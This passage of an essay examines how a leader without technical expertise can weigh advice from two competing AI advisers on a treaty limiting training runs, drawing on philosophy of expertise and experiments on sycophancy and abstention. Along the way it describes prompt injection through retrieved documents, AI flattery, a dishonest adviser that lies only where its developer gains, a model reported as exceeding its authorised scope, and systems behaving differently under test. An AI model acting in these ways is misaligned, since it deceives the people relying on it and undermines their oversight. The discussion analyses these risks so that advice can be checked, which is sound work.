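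Public registers of auditors have the same limitation. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Such a register makes assessors easier to find and hold responsible, but it doesn't show that any of them can judge a strategy.

### What an adviser would have to show

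If these audits don't cover advice, a leader might want to know what a suitable one would examine. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose three requirements for AI systems that people rely on for knowledge:

- **Competence:** The system should meet agreed standards in its field before wide use, with experts supervising the tests. It should be able to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists.
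- **Falsifiability:** It should give its claims in a form that others could prove wrong. That includes the evidence behind a conclusion, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour:** It should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views when the evidence changes. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the system has beliefs or intentions as people do.

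Falsifiability is the most useful of these to a novice, because she can ask for it without being able to judge the answer. If the adviser that recommends waiting says that one successful trial on a split training run would change its advice, the leader knows what to watch for. But Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. They also cite research suggesting that people may trust a system too much simply because it offers an explanation.

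The paper is a proposal by employees of a company that sells AI systems. They still want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before a system works without supervision in fields such as medicine, rather than leaving developers to judge their own systems. They compare this with the peer review and professional penalties that support trust in human experts.

### The adviser's interests

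Goldman's fourth source of evidence, the experts' interests and biases, is often the easiest for a novice to judge. If the novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival and nothing else to go on, Goldman says she should trust the rival more. The biased expert needn't be lying. An expert witness who regularly works for the defence has a financial reason to give strong testimony in every trial, and this may affect what the witness sincerely believes.

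His evidence comes from a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit funding, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may not be due to bias, because companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, knowing who paid helps a reader interpret the result, since an unfavourable conclusion from a company-funded study is much more surprising than a favourable one.

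The leader can apply this to her advisers. Suppose the adviser that recommends waiting comes from the company with the largest training runs, which would lose most under the agreement. Its recommendation carries less weight because she would expect the same advice from a biased adviser. A recommendation to sign from the same system would deserve more weight. But the other adviser may come from a smaller company that would gain if the agreement held back its rival. Goldman accepts that both experts often have interests, in which case only a clear difference between them helps.

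Levy doubts that novices can judge that difference. Climate sceptics funded by industry reply that climate scientists depend on grants. The tobacco industry paid for real research on rare causes of lung cancer, partly to cultivate friendly experts. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting and public grants weren't. This is a fair objection to using interests to settle a scientific dispute. But the leader is asking only whether a particular company would gain or lose from a particular treaty, and she can answer much of that from its accounts.

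Every AI developer benefits if governments rely more on AI advice, so comparing two commercial systems won't reveal a shared bias toward recommending it. If both systems recommend a permanent AI unit in a leader's office, she should ask someone who doesn't sell AI whether the unit is needed.

Whoever configures the system can also bias its advice. An organisation that offers a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions that users don't see, like those that made Shaw and Nave's chatbot give wrong answers. An official who wants the country to sign could add "emphasise the benefits of early membership" to the instructions for the leader's adviser. Outsiders can influence the advice too. Marchal and colleagues report that current models remain vulnerable to instructions hidden in the documents they retrieve, so a rival state could publish a report on inspection that contains a hidden message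 to AI systems. The leader's staff can ask to see the standing instructions, but they may not notice a hidden message.

### Flattery

The user is another source of bias, since developers want satisfied users and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants for it. When users questioned an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent.

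Newer models are sycophantic too. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic found that both companies' models struggled with sycophancy to some degree, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

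Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery can also hide the bias that a novice is looking for. In three experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A leader who judged bias by her impression of the conversation would probably distrust an adviser merely for disagreeing with her.

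These experiments dealt with personal quarrels and political opinions, so the effect on advice about a treaty may be smaller. The leader can reduce the risk by having an aide who doesn't know her view ask the question. This works less well if the adviser has access to her earlier conversations or speeches.

Machiavelli advised princes to guard against flatterers by assuring a few wise men that they could tell the truth without giving offense. A leader can put the same assurance in an AI adviser's instructions, but the AI may have learned in training that users like a show of frankness followed by agreement.

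### The system's own aims

Training can leave a system with aims that neither its developer nor its users intended. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it hadn't reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI's commercial interests give little reason to doubt this finding, since it stopped a product launch.

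The tests examined the model's actions rather than its advice, but the distinction matters less if an adviser does its own research. A leader who lets it search government files needs it to stay within the limits she sets. A system may also act differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour during an assessment is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

### Competence and honesty

An adviser may lack competence, honesty or both, and each failure gives the leader a different problem. Suppose the adviser that recommends waiting says it will be five years before inspectors can detect a split training run.

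If the adviser is honest but incompetent, it may have misread the only published trial. It will report its source and reasoning openly, so the rival adviser or an engineer has a good chance of finding the mistake. Its errors are also about as likely to favour signing as waiting. But openness can't supply knowledge the adviser lacks, so asking it to explain itself again won't help the leader.

If the adviser is competent but dishonest, it may estimate two years but say five because delay benefits its developer. It could still have an excellent record on the 300 short-term questions from the leader's staff, because none of those affected the developer's profits. It will probably pass consistency checks too, since it knows enough to keep its false answers consistent. It gives false answers only on questions where it has something to gain, so its record on other questions is weak evidence of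 its honesty on those. The leader would do better to ask an adviser whose developer has the opposite interest, and to have her staff check every source.

A good forecasting record isn't enough to show that an adviser is both competent and honest, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose the leader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is competent and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that it is honest on this subject. The chance that it is both is 64 per cent. If its forecasts raise her confidence in its competence to 99 per cent, the chance that it is both rises to about 79 per cent, and further forecasts on unrelated subjects can't take it above 80. Only evidence about its honesty can do that, such as an auditor's report on how the developer trained it, or a recommendation that goes against the developer's interests.

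She needs to rely on both qualities only for claims she can't check, such as when inspectors will be able to detect a split run. She can check the adviser's description of a treaty clause against the text.

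## Extending trust from what a leader can already check

A leader may be able to use the advice she can check to decide how far to trust the advice she can't. She could test her two advisers on questions she can answer herself, then on questions that people she trusts can answer, and each time the advisers do well, rely on them slightly further beyond what she can check. If she learns from the advisers along the way, she can also judge more for herself. This is probably the most practical reply to the recognition regress, provided that each step adds more judgement than it requires.

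### Four steps towards the treaty

The leader starts with a tax treaty she once fought a case about. She asks both advisers ten questions on it and marks the answers herself. If an adviser invents a clause or misses the exception that decided the case, she can spot the error without help. The law may have changed since she practised, so she should look up any answer she disagrees with before marking it wrong.

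She learns less from a pass. Suppose an adviser is one of two kinds. An all-rounder answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether they concern treaty clauses or inspection. A good reader also gets 90 per cent right on clauses but only guesses about inspection. A hundred correct answers about clauses would not change the leader's odds on which kind she has, because both kinds answer those questions equally well.

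For the next step, the leader needs the government engineer, who writes five yes-or-no questions about published inspection trials and checks the answers against the original reports. If an adviser gets all five right, the odds that it is an all-rounder rise about nineteenfold (1.8⁵). But the leader is now relying on the engineer, and Levy would point out that the leader is extending trust she already had. The step fails if the engineer checked the answers with the same chatbot, or if the engineer's department hopes to run the inspections and she chose questions that serve that aim.

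The leader then asks how soon inspectors will be able to detect a split training run, which nobody can look up. The wait adviser has reported past trials accurately, so she gives its forecast of five years some weight. But reporting a trial takes careful reading, and forecasting the next one takes judgement about engineering, budgets and how hard states will try to cheat. A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post about AI advisers, observed that AI systems can become superhuman where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback, as in games, mathematics and coding, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. A leader can only test an adviser on questions with known answers, which come mostly from the areas where AI systems are strong. Good results on these tests will therefore tend to make an adviser look better at strategy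 than it is.

She can shorten this step by looking for a question in between. For example, she can ask both advisers to predict the results of an unpublished trial if the engineer has already seen them.

Finally, the leader uses one adviser as a tutor. She spends two days asking it how inspectors detect training runs, then rereads the forty pages and notices weak arguments that she missed before. This could be the most valuable step because it improves her own judgement, which seemed to decide who gained from AI advice in the Kenyan experiment. But if the adviser's answers wrongly implied that detection was far off, she would learn the same mistake and find its recommendation more convincing when she reread it.

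### A source that vouches for itself

Philosophers have argued about circles like this since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. She does the same for ten days, then infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. A broken gauge would have got the same perfect record, because she checked each reading only against itself.

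Stewart Cohen wrote about the wider puzzle in 2002, and philosophers call it the problem of easy knowledge. Someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and infers that it can't be a white table under a red light. She seems to have ruled out red lighting without checking the lamp. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) also raises the opposing point that if a way of forming beliefs is legitimate, it is hard to say why nobody may use it to show its own legitimacy.

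In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, David Barnett argues that Roxanne made her mistake on the first day. She had no reason to think the gauge reliable, so she wasn't entitled to believe that the tank was full, or anything she inferred from that. Philosophers who allow people to believe unverified sources have to find the mistake later. Barnett thinks they will struggle, because someone who is entitled to believe both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full can hardly refuse to believe that the gauge is right.

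The leader doesn't have to settle this dispute, since both sides reject Roxanne's method, but it does affect how she treats a forecast about split runs from an adviser that nobody has tested on inspection. On Barnett's view, she needs some reason to think the adviser reliable before she believes the forecast at all. On the more generous view, she may believe it provisionally but can't then count it as a success for the adviser.

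Barnett's other example lets us put numbers on the difference between self-certification and an independent check. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, and a fool would say it half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three kinds equally likely, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight only from 33 to 40 per cent, and asking again won't help him tell a knight from a knave.

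If Raymond asks whether two and two make four, every knave will say no, so a yes raises the chance that the stranger is a knight to 67 per cent. After five right answers to such questions, the chance is 97 per cent. Raymond learns much more from asking questions he can already answer than from asking the stranger about himself.

The leader's situation is harder than the island puzzle in one respect. A knight on the island tells the truth about everything, but an AI adviser may be reliable about treaty clauses and unreliable about inspection.

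Self-certification is harder to notice when nobody directly asks the adviser whether it is reliable. The leader's staff might ask an adviser to summarise its own forecasting record, or let it write and mark its own test. An independent check needs evidence from another source that could count against the adviser. Roxanne could test her fuel gauge by filling up at a petrol station. If the gauge reads "empty" but her 50-litre tank takes only ten litres, the gauge is wrong. After her two days of tuition, the leader could have the engineer question her on points that the tutor never saw in advance. She could also have the rival adviser criticise the lesson, as in a debate before a weaker judge, though the two systems may share some mistakes.

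### How far to defer

Once an adviser has earned some trust, the leader has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person who recognises an authority should let its judgement replace her own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. On this view, called preemptionism, the leader still has her own reasons but stops weighing them.

The main argument for extending trust is that it can make the leader's decisions more accurate. Suppose the AI adviser is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the leader on 60, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the adviser will be right on 32 of those. If the leader overrules it on a quarter of the disagreements without knowing where it is wrong, she turns about eight right answers into wrong ones and corrects about three. She scores about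 75, but would have scored 80 if she had always followed its advice.

Jennifer Lackey replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that someone could get the same score by keeping her own reasons but giving the expert's word so much weight that it always decides her answer. Lackey adds that some policies do better than always deferring, such as following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong. If the leader overrules the adviser only on four questions where she can see that it has misread a clause, she scores 84. She could not notice the misreadings if she had set aside what she knows about treaties.

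Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous claim, such as a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour for life, can destroy a person's belief that someone is an authority. Lackey answers that a claim seems outrageous only in light of a person's other beliefs, so the patient must have been weighing the doctor's word against them. Preemptionism also offers little help with the leader's problem of two authorities who contradict each other, because she has to weigh something to choose between them.

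Lackey treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. She compares experts with personal trainers, who may do nearly all the lifting for a beginner but only watch a stronger client. She also thinks a novice who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues more clearly, listens better and takes the novice's concerns seriously.

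That last suggestion was more useful when only people gave advice, because nearly every AI system is fluent and patient. These qualities still help a leader who wants to understand the subject, as long as someone else then checks her understanding.

One objection is that a complete novice has nothing to weigh. Lackey imagines asking a forensic scientist about gunshot residue with no idea how to assess the answer. She replies that the novice may still have evidence about the scientist, if not about the residue. This is Goldman's R* again. Her reply also concedes a good deal, because a novice in that position will believe whatever the scientist says, and an observer couldn't tell that novice from a preemptionist.

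Another of Lackey's cases applies to what a leader does after she has decided. Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a brief conversation with a competent colleague. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but argues that she shouldn't state it as an expert, because she can't answer the patient's questions about it. A leader who tells parliament that the country should wait, knowing only that a well-tested AI system recommended it, would be in the same position.

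The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some field. Preemptionism looks especially attractive there, since such systems don't get tired and may have fewer conflicts of interest. But he thinks its usual faults get worse. Users may assume that an impressive system has already considered whatever they know, and it gives them fewer signs of trouble than a person who hesitates. He proposes that users defer by default and hold back under any of four conditions. The treaty question meets at least two of them:

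- **The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.** Nobody has validated an AI adviser on agreements to limit training runs, because none has existed before.
- **The system shows bias or keeps making the same errors.** The leader's staff can look for this in the test results.
- **A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** Her two advisers disagree, and so far she has no good reason to rank one far above the other.
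- **The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.** A rival's finance minister may have told her privately that his government will sign whatever she does.

On Lange's account, she shouldn't simply defer to either adviser about signing, but she might defer to one about what a published trial found. He thinks few current systems qualify for deference, and that some medical imaging tools come close.

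Lange says that an AI system's output should be one reason among others, but under his rule the user defers whenever none of the four conditions holds, which is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions. A leader with only a vague doubt would ignore it under the rule, whereas if she weighed all her evidence she would become slightly less confident.

### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

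Advisers can make the leader's task easier by showing her where to stop trusting them. For example, an adviser that admits it can't estimate when inspectors will detect split runs has marked one of Lange's boundaries for her. AI developers call this kind of admission abstention.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react when an AI system sometimes withholds advice. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. For each of eight personal finance decisions, participants answered alone, saw a message from an AI system, and then answered again. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the system would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw only "No advice available." Participants never found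 out whether any answer was right.

The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest switched in 38.2 per cent of responses if the system had always advised, and in 53.3 per cent if it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the rate was 73.4 per cent if it had always advised and 68.1 per cent if it had sometimes abstained, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstaining depended on how good people thought they were, and their actual accuracy didn't predict it.

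Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. When they had started with a wrong answer, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7 per cent of the time early on and 41.4 per cent later. With the system that sometimes abstained, the figures were 60.6 and 67.2 per cent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the abstaining system less tiring (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). By their own estimate, however, mental effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. An exploratory analysis also suggests that self-rated experts ended up with more correct answers when the system could abstain.

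The most important detail for a leader is that the researchers chose at random which questions the system declined to answer. Its refusals gave no information about which questions were hard, yet confident people still became more willing to follow it. A developer could get the same effect by having its adviser decline a few questions for show.

A leader can test whether an AI adviser's admissions of doubt are informative. Her staff could ask it 100 questions with known answers, requiring a best guess each time and a flag on any question it would rather not answer. If it is wrong on half the flagged questions and a tenth of the others, the flags help her judge which answers to doubt. If the two error rates are the same, she should ignore the flags. The test also gives her a legitimate way to use the adviser's statements about itself, because her staff have checked earlier statements of that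 kind against answers from other sources.

### An adviser that questions the decision

Both of the leader's advisers accepted her question as she put it, whether to sign now or wait a year. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests this is common. Its author wrote four scenarios, drafted the advice they hoped to see, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

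In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks what to do after the safety team, unable to rule out that a new model is deceptive, recommends a pause. Two rivals are apparently close behind and not pausing. The current systems mostly produced detailed strategic analysis. They rarely addressed whether there were options besides pausing and continuing, or whether one person should make the decision. The hoped-for answer suggests a 90-day pause with stated criteria for resuming, and contacting the rivals directly, since the rumours may be false. It also includes a warning that anyone in this position would be inclined to overrate their own company's safety culture, and a question about the conditions under which the chief executive would actually stop.

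An advantage of this kind of help is that a novice can often check it. If an adviser proposes signing with a reservation about split runs, a leader who used to be a tax lawyer can read the treaty to see whether it permits reservations. If the adviser asks whether the three-week deadline is real, a phone call may settle it. She doesn't need to learn any engineering to see that she had left out an option.

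Forethought also wants advisers to raise wider ethical considerations openly. In another scenario, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. Forethought hopes the adviser will pick the ones that suit the senator's aims, then separately mention a pandemic bill that would win few votes but might matter enormously. Because the adviser keeps its own concern separate from the answer, the aide can give it less weight. An adviser could still steer a leader by choosing which concerns to mention, and the leader wouldn't see the ones it left out.

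The note is based on a couple of days' work, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative. Nobody tested whether people made better decisions after receiving the kind of advice the author hopes for. One of its rules of thumb, that an adviser should challenge the user's framing if the user would thank it now or in hindsight, also needs care. Developers can easily measure immediate thanks, but a system that learned from them would learn to flatter.

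### The dispute over wise AI advisers

Some researchers want developers to make wisdom an explicit goal when they build AI advisers. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that such advisers could help governments avoid an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. He imagines that every government trusts an adviser that reasons reliably, and that the advisers share enough of their methods to trust one another's reasoning. If the explosion were dangerous, every adviser would warn against it, and each government would know that the others had heard the same warning. He insists that nobody should build this conclusion into the advisers beforehand, because that would destroy the trust.

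When advisers use the same methods to reason, the fact that they agree is weak evidence that they are right. Their agreement could still help governments predict what their rivals will do, which is much of what the leader wants to know about the treaty.

Goldhaber assumes that AI advisers will produce good answers but worries, among other doubts, that confirming the answers are good may be too hard. His later post, *Good AI Epistemics*, proposes testing whether AI systems show the reasoning habits people want in a trusted adviser. Those tests would face an objection from a reader's comment on the post, that skill in fields with plenty of feedback may not carry over to strategy.

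In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Chris Leong says he thinks it is risky to train an AI system on people's ratings of wise answers, because wisdom is contested and usually shows only over long periods and in many situations. The system might learn to sound wise to its raters. He prefers to train separate systems to imitate particular people whom the developer considers wise. The developer can then check each system fairly easily by asking the person it imitates, "Would you say this?" If that person has died, the developer can hold back some of their writings from training and see whether the system matches them. Leong also expects users to trust imitations less blindly, since the imitated people will visibly disagree with one another.

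The check shows whether the system resembles the person, but someone still has to decide whether the person was wise. Leong replies that the other methods also involve such choices but hide them, while imitation makes them visible. Imitation works best for a leader who already has good grounds for trusting someone. If she worked for ten years with a foreign minister whose judgement she came to respect, she would have some reason to trust an imitation of him. She would have much less reason to trust it on how inspectors detect training runs, a question he may never have considered.

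*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, which won a prize in the same essay competition as Leong's entry, makes the case against. The essay defines wisdom as the ability to form good views intuitively, partly to distinguish it from careful reasoning. People can easily report an intuition but often can't explain it, and the reasons they offer afterwards may not be the real ones. Early advanced AI systems may have better intuitions than people but still not be reliable enough for people to accept them on faith. The essay therefore argues for a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher, which would reason in explicit steps that people could check, over a "Dalai Lama AI", which would offer insights that nobody could trace. Developers might build the second kind once they were very confident in their systems.

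In reply, one reader announced a forthcoming series arguing "the exact opposite" and linked to notes on the promise of AI systems that repeatedly improve their own wisdom, an idea Leong also discusses. Another reader agreed with the essay and wanted AI systems that excel at writing out their reasoning faithfully, rather than at producing good answers in one go.

Much of the disagreement comes from how "wisdom" is defined. Cotton-Barratt's competition used the word for thinking that avoids large-scale errors, and an adviser could do that in explicit steps. Explicit steps also protect the leader less than the essay suggests, because she can follow only some of them and the written reasoning may not be how the adviser reached its answer.

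Even so, the essay is right about her case. Its main example of intuition is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. One part of the program quickly suggests promising moves but can't explain them. People could trust those suggestions because every game ended with a winner. The leader's choice will produce no such result, so an unexplained suggestion about the treaty would give her nothing to test. If an adviser gives its reasons, she can at least take them to the engineer one at a time.
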